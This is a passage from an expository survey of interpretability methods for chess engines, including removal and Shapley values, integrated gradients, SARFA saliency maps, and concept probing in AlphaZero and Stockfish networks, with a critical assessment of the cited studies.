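Other tools handle illegal boards differently. *The REAL value of chess pieces*, a blog post on Lichess, describes a browser extension that calculates removal values with a search. In one puzzle, removing a white bishop made the board invalid, so the extension gave the bishop a value that the post calls "nonsensical".

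| Method | Source of the scores | Treatment of illegal boards |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's "eval" command | Network alone | Evaluates them anyway |
| *The REAL value of chess pieces* | Stockfish 16.1, depth 20 | Can give a meaningless value |
| Tang and colleagues | Stockfish 17, depth 20 | Leave the piece out |
| Spinnato | Stockfish 17.1, 0.1 seconds per board | Gives the other side the move, then uses 0.5 if that fails |

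Each of these has drawbacks. When Tang and colleagues left pieces out, they lost only about 1% of values, including some lost for other reasons, but the missing pieces are often ones that shield a king. Giving the move to the other side can change the score a great deal in a sharp position. A score of 0.5 may be far from the truth. If White would be winning at 0.95 without a certain pawn, and the program records 0.5 instead, the pawn's value comes out 0.45 too high. Skipping the test altogether is also risky, because Stockfish may crash on illegal positions, according to its FAQ.

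Most altered boards are legal but unlikely, and a network may also evaluate these badly. Zhou and colleagues found this in KataGo, whose training games nearly always have similar numbers of black and white stones. Once they had removed many more stones of one colour than the other, removing further stones of that colour hardly changed the score. This made the effects of large groups look stronger, so they subtracted a correction for each degree of imbalance.

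One reply is that people do the same thing. Spinnato points out that chess teachers have long asked students to imagine a position without some of its pieces. Another reply is that a removal value correctly describes the network's output even when the board is impossible. Both replies have some force, but the second concedes a lot, because the program never meets an impossible board during a game, and a person asking about a real move has little use for the network's behaviour there. It would be sensible for any tool that prints removal values to mark the ones that depend on an illegal board.

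Of the entries in the table, only the "eval" command measures what the evaluator depends on. The others run a search after each removal, and removing a piece may completely change the best moves. In the blog post's puzzle, a black rook on f8 had no value because White was going to capture it in every reasonable line. A network that looked only at the current board might well count the rook at nearly its full value.

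Both numbers are valid. A player who wants to know what matters for the rest of the game should use the search, and a programmer who wants to understand the network should turn it off. Searches add noise, particularly when they stop after a tenth of a second, because a faster computer would look further in the same time and might return a different score.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

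Shapley values need a separate evaluation for every altered board. Integrated gradients, which Lin and colleagues used to compare two actions, needs far fewer evaluations because it uses the network's slopes. It multiplies the change in each input by the average slope along a straight line from one set of inputs to the other. When explaining a single position, the method has to start the line from a chosen baseline, and the attributions add up to the difference between the position's score and the baseline's. Integrated gradients requires access to the network's internals, while removal values need only its output.

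Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, used it on networks like AlphaZero's. The input to such a network is a stack of 8 × 8 grids. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 elsewhere, another does the same for knights, and so on. The researchers had added grids for information the network could already have worked out, such as the difference in material and a map of all of one player's pieces, and wanted to know whether the network used the added grids.

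Of the new inputs, the two maps of all pieces had the most influence when attributions were averaged over many positions, and the history of recent moves had little. However, the maps repeat information already in the grids for separate pieces. The network could divide the weight between the two copies in many ways, as with correlated features in a linear evaluator. A large attribution shows that the network uses a map, but better evidence that the new inputs help comes from matches, where they raised the program's rating by about 97 points, give or take 30.

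The grids for the kings had little influence, but Czech and colleagues warn that this may be misleading. A safe king raises the score and an exposed one lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out in an average even if the king matters in every position.

The baseline is a second reason. Czech and colleagues used the average of all their validation positions as the baseline. That average spreads the king over the board, with perhaps 0.4 of it on g1 and smaller fractions elsewhere, but the fractions add up to one king, just as in the real position. If a network added a fixed bonus for having a king anywhere on the board, the attribution to the king's grid would be exactly zero with this baseline. With an empty board as the baseline, it would be the whole bonus. Neither result is a mistake, because they compare the position with different things.

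Fractions of pieces also cause a theoretical problem. Let x and y be 1 when two pieces are on the board and 0 when they are not, and take two evaluators:

E₁ = x × y and E₂ = x² × y

E₁ and E₂ are identical on real boards, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so a program would play the same moves with either. Integrated gradients, with an empty board as the baseline, gives each piece ½ for E₁, but for E₂ it gives the first piece ⅔ and the second ⅓. The difference comes entirely from boards with fractions of a piece on them, which can't exist. Shapley values use only boards with whole pieces, so they give each piece ½ in both cases.

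Shapley values are limited in a different way because they don't show how far the score would fall if a piece were removed. In the earlier case, the rook had a Shapley value of 0.275 and the bishop had 0.175. Another evaluator might give White a score of 0.775 with the rook alone, 0.675 with the bishop alone and 0.95 with both. Each piece then adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, yet the Shapley values are the same as before. Removing the rook would lower White's chances to 0.60 under the first evaluator and 0.675 under the second. Someone who had only the Shapley values would have to remove the rook to find out which.

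Reporting both the removal value and the Shapley value would avoid some of this confusion. In the first evaluator, the rook's removal value of 0.35 is higher than its Shapley value of 0.275, which shows that the rook gains from the bishop's presence. In the second, both values are 0.275.

The baseline is easier to choose when the question is about a preference. Someone who asks why a program prefers move A to move B has already chosen the position after B as the baseline, and that position is legal and contains only whole pieces.

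## Which parts of the board account for the choice between two moves?

A map of removal values shows which pieces a position's score depends on, but not which ones affect the choice of move. A queen worth 900 centipawns after either move A or move B would stand out on both maps but would not affect the choice between the two moves.

To find the pieces that affect the choice, a program can measure how much each removal changes the gap between the two moves. If Q(A) is its score for move A, and Q′(A) is its score for A with piece x off the board, the effect of x on the preference is

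[Q(A) − Q(B)] − [Q′(A) − Q′(B)]

A piece's effect on the score gap between moves A and B equals its removal value after A minus its removal value after B. The effect is 0 for the queen, which is worth 900 centipawns after either move, and 30 for a pawn worth 130 after A and 100 after B. These effects don't have to add up to the gap, for the same reason that removal values don't add up to a score.

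### Subtracting Shapley values

Shapley values do add up. If both positions use the same baseline, as in Spinnato's method, subtracting the values piece by piece divides the whole gap:

V(A) − V(B) = Σ [φ(x after A) − φ(x after B)]

The sum runs over the pieces, but the two positions may not contain the same ones. Spinnato's method identifies a piece by its type, colour and square, so a rook that is on e4 after one move and on e1 after the other counts as two unrelated pieces. To compare the moves, the program has to treat these as the same rook, and it has to give a captured piece a value of zero in the position where it is missing.

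The arithmetic then works, but the credit can go to unexpected parts of the board. Suppose White has a rook and Black has a knight. Move A captures the knight, and move B moves the rook to another square. White's expected scores (invented, as before) are 0.50 with only the kings, 0.50 with the kings and the knight, 0.98 with the kings and the rook, and 0.60 with all four pieces.

| Piece | Shapley value after A | Shapley value after B | Difference |
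|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | +0.48 | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Knight | 0 | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Total | +0.48 | +0.10 | +0.38 |

Move A only removes the knight, but the knight accounts for just half of the gap in evaluation between A and B. The other half is attributed to the rook, as if it had moved to a better square. This happens because the rook's value after B is an average of what it adds with the knight on the board (0.10) and without it (0.48). After A there is no knight, so the rook gets the full 0.48.

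Something similar can happen without a capture. In the earlier example, the rook and bishop gave White 0.70 and 0.60 alone and 0.95 together. Suppose A puts the rook where the two pieces score 0.95 together, and B puts it where they score only 0.80. The positions differ only in where the rook stands, but subtraction still credits the rook and the bishop with 0.075 each, even though the bishop hasn't moved.

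We could instead give the whole 0.15 to the rook, since nothing else differs, but that would be almost useless, though correct. A player already knows that the rook moved and wants to know why its new square is good. The bishop is part of that answer, so its share is informative as long as nobody takes it to mean that the bishop itself has improved.

### SARFA, a map for one move

Spinnato contrasts these values, which explain a position's score, with an older method that explains a choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes this method, called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It produces a saliency map, a picture of the board that highlights the most important inputs.

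In one example from Puri and colleagues, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen on d1 plays no part in this, but removing her changes the score of every move. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different move, bishop to b4, more attractive. Puri and colleagues wanted a map that highlighted the knight and left out the queen and the pawn.

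SARFA starts from the program's score for every legal move and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

The sum runs over all the moves b, and higher-scoring moves get higher probabilities. The next step is to remove one piece and repeat the calculation, using only moves that are legal on both boards. If P′ stands for the probabilities without the piece, the fall in the chosen move's probability is

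Δp = P(chosen move) − P′(chosen move)

This is what makes the method "specific", because a piece that helps every move equally has no effect on the probabilities.

SARFA then sets the chosen move aside and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Call these R before the removal and R′ after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is

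D = Σ R′(a) × ln(R′(a) / R(a))

D is 0 when the other moves keep the same proportions, and it grows as those proportions shift. The method converts it to K = 1 / (1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as D grows. A low K means that the piece strongly affects how the other moves compare with one another. Puri and colleagues take this as a sign that the piece isn't relevant to the chosen move.

The piece's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

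S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A piece therefore scores highly only if removing it lowers the evaluator's preference for the chosen move and leaves its relative preferences among the other moves roughly unchanged.

Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 pawns and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program chooses A. The table shows the effect of removing each of three pieces.

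| Piece removed | Scores of A, B and C afterwards | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −3, −4, −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | −1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The queen's saliency is zero because removing it lowers all three scores by 5. Removing the knight lowers only A's score. Removing the pawn leaves A's score at 2 but raises C's to 3, which lowers A's probability. The probabilities of B and C relative to each other change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.12 and 0.88. That makes D about 0.83, so the pawn's saliency is 0.48 rather than the 0.59 it would be if K were 1.

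Puri and colleagues compared SARFA with two earlier methods, which would give different results here. Iyer and colleagues (2018) used the fall in the chosen move's own score, which is 5 for the queen, 3 for the knight and 0 for the pawn. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) used two measures. The first is half the squared change in the position's value, which would also be largest for the queen. The second is half the squared change in the list of move probabilities, which is 0 for the queen and 0.27 for both the knight and the pawn, so it doesn't distinguish a piece that supports A from one that holds C back.

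### Which question does SARFA answer?

The pawn belongs on the map if the reader wants to know why the program prefers A to C, but not if the reader only wants to know why A is a good move. Without the pawn, C would score higher than A. Removing it changes A's lead over C from +2 to −1, an effect of 3, which is as large as the knight's. SARFA is designed to give such pieces little weight. In the example with the bishop, the pawn on c6 may be the best answer to "why not bishop to b4?"

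The formula also can't distinguish a piece that supports A from one that restrains all the alternatives equally. If removing a piece left A at 2 and raised B and C by 3 each, its saliency would be 0.73, the same as the knight's. This is reasonable for a method that explains a choice, but readers may assume that a highlighted piece helps the move.

The saliency map also depends on the units of the scores, so anyone who uses the formula has to choose a scale. Suppose removing a bishop lowers A's score from 2 pawns to 1.1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The bishop accounts for nine-tenths of A's lead over B, and its saliency is 0.36. In centipawns, the scores are 200, 100 and 0 before the removal and 110, 100 and 0 after it. The softmax function gives A a probability of almost exactly 1 in both cases, so the bishop's saliency is about zero.

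Some pieces need separate rules because the formula doesn't work for them. Removing the piece that moves makes the chosen move illegal, so the formula can't score that piece. It also can't score a piece that a pawn captures in the ordinary way, because a pawn can't move diagonally to an empty square. If removing a piece makes the chosen move more probable, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean is not meaningful.

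### Comparing the maps with experts

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces important to that move, and the researchers kept the majority's choices. They measured how well the maps matched these choices by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly picked important piece has a higher saliency than a randomly picked unimportant one. Random scores would give 0.5. SARFA reached 0.92, higher than both earlier methods.

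The harmonic mean matched the experts better than Δp or K alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. The researchers then removed from each position a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant, and drew the maps again. The result was still 0.92, and it was the same when they instead removed a piece that SARFA had scored as unimportant.

These results show that SARFA tends to pick out the pieces that strong players consider important to a tactic, but not that its map is faithful to an evaluator. The experts explained the correct move, not the program's calculation, and the scores came from Stockfish 10, a 2018 version that combined a handwritten evaluator with a deep search. In a puzzle, the search usually finds a forced win, so a piece can get high saliency because the winning line needs it, even if no term in the evaluator reflects its role.

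In one illustration, Stockfish captures on h7 with its queen, and Black's king has to take the queen. White's rook then gives checkmate from h5, because a white bishop guards g6, the king's escape square. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. A player who saw it would have a good chance of finding the idea, although the map doesn't show the order of the moves or what the bishop is for.

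A map can also change with the move it explains. For one position, Puri and colleagues drew maps for the three best moves. Only one of them, for a queen move that protects a pawn on g7, highlights that pawn.

The SARFA paper's Go example uses MiniGo, an open-source program trained with methods from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Four white stones threaten three black ones near a corner, and Black begins to surround the white stones. SARFA highlights the four white stones and the black stones that may help capture them. The method of Greydanus and colleagues highlights almost every stone on the board, while the method of Iyer and colleagues highlights only a few. The example covers a single position, and the researchers had no expert labels for Go.

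### Do the maps help players?

Puri and colleagues also gave 15 puzzles, with an average difficulty of 1800, to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. For each puzzle, players saw either the plain position or the position with a map from one of the three methods.

| Help given | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
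| Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

The figures favour SARFA, but the paper's account of them is inconsistent. According to the text, the maps of Iyer and colleagues were marginally better than no map, but in the table, players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. The paper also reports that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing methods, but neither number follows from the table. The researchers report no significance tests. If players saw the four versions equally often, each percentage comes from about 150 attempts, many of them by the same players.

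The experiment also doesn't distinguish explaining the program's choice from giving the player a hint. A map of the winning move shows a player which pieces to look at, and a chess teacher's arrows would do the same without reflecting anything in the program. The most useful result may be that players did poorly with the other two maps, which suggests that highlighting the wrong pieces can be worse than highlighting nothing.

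### Changes made for chess

SARFA scores a piece by removing it, so it can't highlight an empty square, even though an open file or an escape square may be the reason for a move. It can't score the kings either. Like removal values, it tests one piece at a time, so it misses pieces that can stand in for each other. Puri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest adding pieces as well as removing them.

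Several later projects adapt such maps to chess, including Fritz and Fürnkranz's *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021). A thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME, which fits a simple model to a program's outputs on many altered inputs and uses the simple model's weights as measures of importance. Its method moves pieces as well as removing them, so it can give the king a score. On 102 puzzles, it performed about as well as the best existing methods.

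*PVCFA* (Principal Variation Context Feature Attribution) is another alternative to SARFA. As its name indicates, it takes account of the expected line of play, which could help with moves like the queen sacrifice, where the bishop comes into play only after Black has replied.

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) is more sceptical of removing pieces, because it isn't obvious how to alter a chess position and keep the result close to the original. The paper also tests Grad-CAM, an image-recognition method that uses a network's gradients, and finds that the resulting maps don't necessarily apply to the whole position. It proposes "information importance maps" instead, which aim to give strong guarantees about what information the network uses.

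### What happens when the network is random?

A convincing saliency map can mislead people. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes an experiment in which people used these maps to judge which concept mattered to an image classifier. They were right only 52% of the time but felt very confident.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A faithful map should change in both cases, because the network no longer computes the same thing. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the later layers became random, so they can't have depended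 much on what those layers had learned.

The last layer of a game-playing network often turns a shared description of the position into separate scores for each move. A saliency map that stays the same when that layer is randomized can therefore show what is noticeable in the position, but not why one move scores higher than another. For agents that play Atari video games, the maps from a popular method that adds noise to the image depended little on the output layer. Making the method focus on a specific action fixed this, which supports SARFA's emphasis on the chosen move.

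Passing the check is only a minimum. A map can change completely when the weights do and still highlight the wrong pieces.

### Does the highlighting follow the object?

A stronger test starts from a specific claim that someone has based on a saliency map. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and can score heavily by opening a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball behind the bricks. Saliency maps of trained programs had highlighted the area around the tunnel, and people took this to mean that the programs had learned to aim for it.

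In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) used a version of the game with an editable screen and reflected the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side. If the program recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have moved too, but it did not follow the tunnel consistently. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers must then test by changing the situation and watching what the program does.

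Pálsson and Björnsson's *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* evaluates saliency methods on a network for Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get one piece to the far end of the board. It concludes that the more applicable methods give insight into which pieces matter. Pálsson's thesis compares win rates after removing the piece that each method ranks highest or lowest, and checks how each method rates the piece that will make the winning move four plies later. Comparing win rates tests the ranking against real play, but mainly shows which pieces matter to the result. To test whether a highlighted piece explains a choice, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the program chooses a different move.

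### A test with known answers

For some questions about chess, the rules can supply a correct explanation. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) trained a network on 30 million positions from Lichess games to recognize checkmate, check and no check. The network was right on 99% of 10,000 unseen positions. They then used the rules to mark the squares that explain each answer. For checkmate, these are the squares of pieces whose removal would end the mate. For check, they are the squares involved in legal moves, because a legal move proves that it isn't mate. For no check, they are all the squares that the opponent controls.

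The researchers compared these squares with the output of several attribution methods. One of their measures is the correlation distance, which ignores the overall scale of the attributions. Subtracting it from 1 gives an ordinary correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Method | Checkmate | Check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece at a time | 0.95 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
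| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradients | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

In one checkmate, a black queen on h5 attacks White's king. White's pawn on g2 blocks the king, and a black pawn on f4 guards another escape square. Four gradient-based maps clearly highlighted the king and queen but gave little weight to the two pawns, although the mate depends on both. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods may detect that a queen near a king often means mate, but miss the subtler rules.

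The 0.95 in the table suggests that the gradient maps are more at fault than the network. Removing a piece changed the network's answer in almost the same pattern as it changes the true answer, so the network did generally respond to the essential pieces. Mücke and Pfahler name integrated gradients as the closest method for checkmate because it had the smallest Euclidean distance. But that measure also penalises differences in scale, and the raw values from removing pieces were much larger than the zeros and ones that marked the correct squares.

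Removing pieces had a built-in advantage on the checkmate question, because the researchers defined the correct answer by removing pieces. It had a similar disadvantage on the other two questions, where many of the marked squares are empty and have no piece to remove. The network may well use other criteria, as Mücke and Pfahler suggest, but because of this disadvantage the poor results for "no check" don't establish that it does.

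Guided Backpropagation had the best correlation for check, even though it failed the test with random weights. A map can resemble the right answer without depending much on what the network has learned, perhaps because the same pieces stand out for other reasons. SARFA's 0.92 agreement with experts therefore does not by itself show that its maps reflect what the network has learned.

A better test for the queen sacrifice on h7 would change the position. If the bishop matters because it guards g6, Stockfish should reject the sacrifice when a pawn is placed between the bishop and g6, but still favor it when the bishop is moved to another square from which it guards g6. If Stockfish rejected the sacrifice both times, the map would have highlighted the right piece, but the explanation Puri and colleagues drew from it would be wrong or incomplete.

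## Does the network use the concepts that players use?

Saliency maps and removal values point to pieces, but players usually explain moves with ideas such as king safety, mobility and threats. Researchers look for these ideas in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

To test whether a network uses an idea that players use, researchers first have to turn the idea into a concept, a function that anyone can compute from a position. "White has both bishops" is a concept with the value 1 or 0, and mobility is one with a range of values. Researchers can take many definitions from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluator.

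### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from the activations in one layer. The researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, records the layer's activations z for each one and calculates the concept's true value c from its definition. The probe is usually a weighted sum:

ĉ = w·z + b

The researcher fits the weights on some of the positions and tests them on the rest. A common measure of success is

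r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. An r² of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no concept, researchers can report accuracy instead, with equal numbers of positions of each kind so that guessing gives 50%.

A high probe score means little without a control. A layer may have thousands of activations, enough for a probe to fit almost anything, so one control trains the probe to predict random numbers instead of the concept. Another trains the same probe directly on the network's input. If it scores equally well there, the layers have not made the concept easier to predict. A third trains the probe on activations from a network with random weights.

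A network can't add information about a position, because it computes everything from the input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. When a probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network has put the information into a more usable form.

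The network may not use a concept even if a probe can predict it from a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, one equal to the material balance and one equal to mobility, and the rest of the network calculates the score from the first alone. A probe for mobility would have an r² of 1, but the mobility activation would have no effect on the score. Or the layer might have only the material activation. The side with more pieces usually has more moves, so a probe for mobility would still do fairly well.

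A linear probe can also miss information that is present. Suppose each side has one bishop, x is +1 if White's moves on light squares and −1 if it moves on dark ones, and y is the same for Black's. The bishops are on opposite colours when xy = −1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe that predicts xy from only x and y has an r² of 0, even though x and y determine xy.

### What appears in AlphaZero, and when

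AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022) studied a network with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. They probed every block at many points during a million training steps.

Their concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 others, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure. For concepts with a range of values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 more. A penalty on the weights kept most of them at zero, so each probe could use only a small share of the activations.

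Many concepts became readable during training, often starting at around 32,000 steps. Stockfish 8's total score was almost unreadable at first. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe after the tenth block predicted it with an r² above 0.75, so the probe's typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average. A second training run produced very similar results.

Concepts also appear at depths that fit the calculation they require. Each step of the network's calculation combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so it takes several blocks to compute where a bishop can go on a long diagonal. Accordingly, probes for checks and for captures of the queen improved over the first few blocks. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept improving throughout the network. The activations therefore contain information about the opponent's next move even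 without a search.

In well-trained networks, other concepts, such as threats and the difference in piece counts, were easiest to predict from early blocks and much harder to predict from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses these quantities in further calculations and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were never easy to predict.

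A probe can score badly because the definition of a concept leaves out something that the network includes. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluator doesn't need to account for such captures because its search plays them out before evaluating. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for them.

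### Does AlphaZero's score follow the concepts?

To connect the concepts with the evaluation, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second kind of model at each stage of training:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here v is the network's value output and c is a list of concept values. The weights describe the network's own scores, whereas the earlier piece values came from a fit to the final results of AlphaZero's games. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the usual piece values after 128,000 training steps.

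The researchers then predicted the score from six of Stockfish's broader concepts, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to predict the score at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many of the concepts in the network. Space began to contribute late and had a fairly low weight, and imbalance, a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, contributed almost nothing.

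Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar view from the games. Before seeing the measurements, he studied 100 games from each of three matches between versions of the network. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely compared with the one trained for 32,000. In his opinion, the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

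The timing is good evidence that AlphaZero's scores came to vary with these concepts. It is weaker evidence that the network calculates the score from them, since it could use other quantities that usually rise and fall with them. Material and imbalance also overlap, so a small weight on imbalance doesn't prove that the network makes no use of it.

Probes can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test. McGrath and colleagues therefore also broke down each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns, or factors, without specifying any concepts in advance, which gave 720 factors across the network. One factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, and another seemed to mark good moves for the player to move. But the researchers could not explain most of the factors in the later blocks, which are closest to the network's choice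 of move. The method may have used the wrong number of factors, or these factors may represent something too complex to recognise on a board.

### Stockfish's network and its old evaluator

Stockfish used to contain both a handwritten evaluator and a network, which allowed a more direct comparison. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) scored 100,000 positions with both evaluators in Stockfish 14.1, then tried to predict each score from the 13 broad concepts that make up the handwritten evaluator.

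To measure how much each concept mattered, they used Shapley values to divide the r² of a linear fit among the concepts.

| Concept | Handwritten evaluator | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Six others together | 0.026 | 0.009 |
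| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 |

"Winnable" mainly lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win. The handwritten column adds up to 1 because that evaluator is the sum of these concepts. The network's column adds up to about 0.75, but according to the paper's text, the concepts explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's score. Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full fit, so the two figures conflict. By either figure, these concepts leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

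Probes gave similar results. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the network's input with the output of its first hidden layer, and every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed. King safety and threats were generally hard to predict.

An evaluator this strong is unlikely to neglect king safety, so Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the network and the handwritten evaluator gave the advantage to opposite sides. The network seemed better at judging threats, including forks, attacks on the king and pawns about to promote. The handwritten evaluator often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety in its own, more effective way.

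That conclusion is plausible, but it comes from looking through examples, and the probes don't show what method the network uses. Players use "king safety" to mean the real danger to the king, but the probe tests for one formula that programmers wrote to estimate that danger. A low score for the formula is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the players' concept.

### Is a readable concept an important one?

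In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the concepts that probes detect best are the ones that matter most. They trained new versions of Stockfish's network, each without any positions that contained a particular concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions, and they used its loss in Elo rating as the measure of the concept's importance.

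| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be useless, and its loss is within the margin of error. They then probed the complete network for all six concepts, using a million positions and three kinds of probe. The correlation between a probe's accuracy and the concept's importance was 0.69 for a linear probe, 0.68 for decision trees and 0.73 for a small neural network.

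These correlations are moderate and, with only six concepts, very uncertain. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the small differences between the probes are not meaningful. The bishop pair and the knight pair are a clearer example, since probes predicted them almost equally well but the bishop pair was worth about twice as much Elo.

When the researchers moved a probe from the complete network to the one trained without the concept, the fall in its accuracy was a better guide to the concept's importance, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.92. Accuracy hardly fell for the less important concepts, so a probe could read a concept from a network that had never trained on an example of it. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a more common control, didn't improve the correlation.

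Elo loss measures how much examples of a concept help a network learn to play well, not how much the concept affects the finished network's score. A network that never sees a bishop pair may learn a substitute, and leaving out those positions also removes anything else they would have taught it. One network trained without one-sided knight pairs, for example, overvalued the second knight.

### Changing the activations

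A more direct test would be to change a concept inside a trained network and see how the output changes, but it is hard to change one concept alone by editing the position. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, moving a pinned queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so the queen's safety can't change without the king's. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead, but this may put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

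Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried a version of this with AlphaZero. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by theme, with 100 positions for each. For each theme they found a concept vector, a direction in the activations that separates positions with the theme from positions without it. They then shifted the activations slightly in that direction:

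new z = (1 − α)z + αβ × (|z| / |v|) × v

Here v is the concept vector, |z| and |v| are the lengths of z and v, and α and β control the size of the shift. Amplifying a theme could make the network solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the improvements were largest for the vectors that had separated unseen positions most accurately.

This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the shift changes the moves in the expected way. It shows that the later layers respond to shifts along the direction, but not how much the direction contributed to any move the unaltered network chose.

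### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used the same puzzles and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper examined a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but is much worse at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back row.

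The researchers chose six themes from the test suite, including knight outposts and control of the centre. They also collected 240 positions from strong players' Chess960 games, 40 for each theme, with labels from experts rated above 2200. They tried three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

On ordinary chess positions, the best probes identified themes with up to about 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network starts with human-like concepts and moves towards "alien" ones as it gets closer to choosing a move.

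The probes used the same examples at every layer, so the activations do change in some way, but the change may only have made the themes harder for these probes to read. Each probe had to find a pattern among 1,024 activations using about 100 ordinary positions per theme, whereas McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 training positions for every concept. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at reading a concept from those numbers, although the concept was certainly present because the numbers still contained nearly everything about the position.

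One of the Chess960 study's own probes raises further doubts. Two of the study's three probes use only the activations at the token (the unit in which a transformer handles its input) from which the network estimates a move's value. The third is a small neural network that uses all 79 tokens. In principle it could copy one of the simpler probes by ignoring the other 78, so it has access to at least as much information. Yet it missed information that the simpler probes found, identifying knight outposts in only 62% of cases, compared with 80% and 84% for the others.

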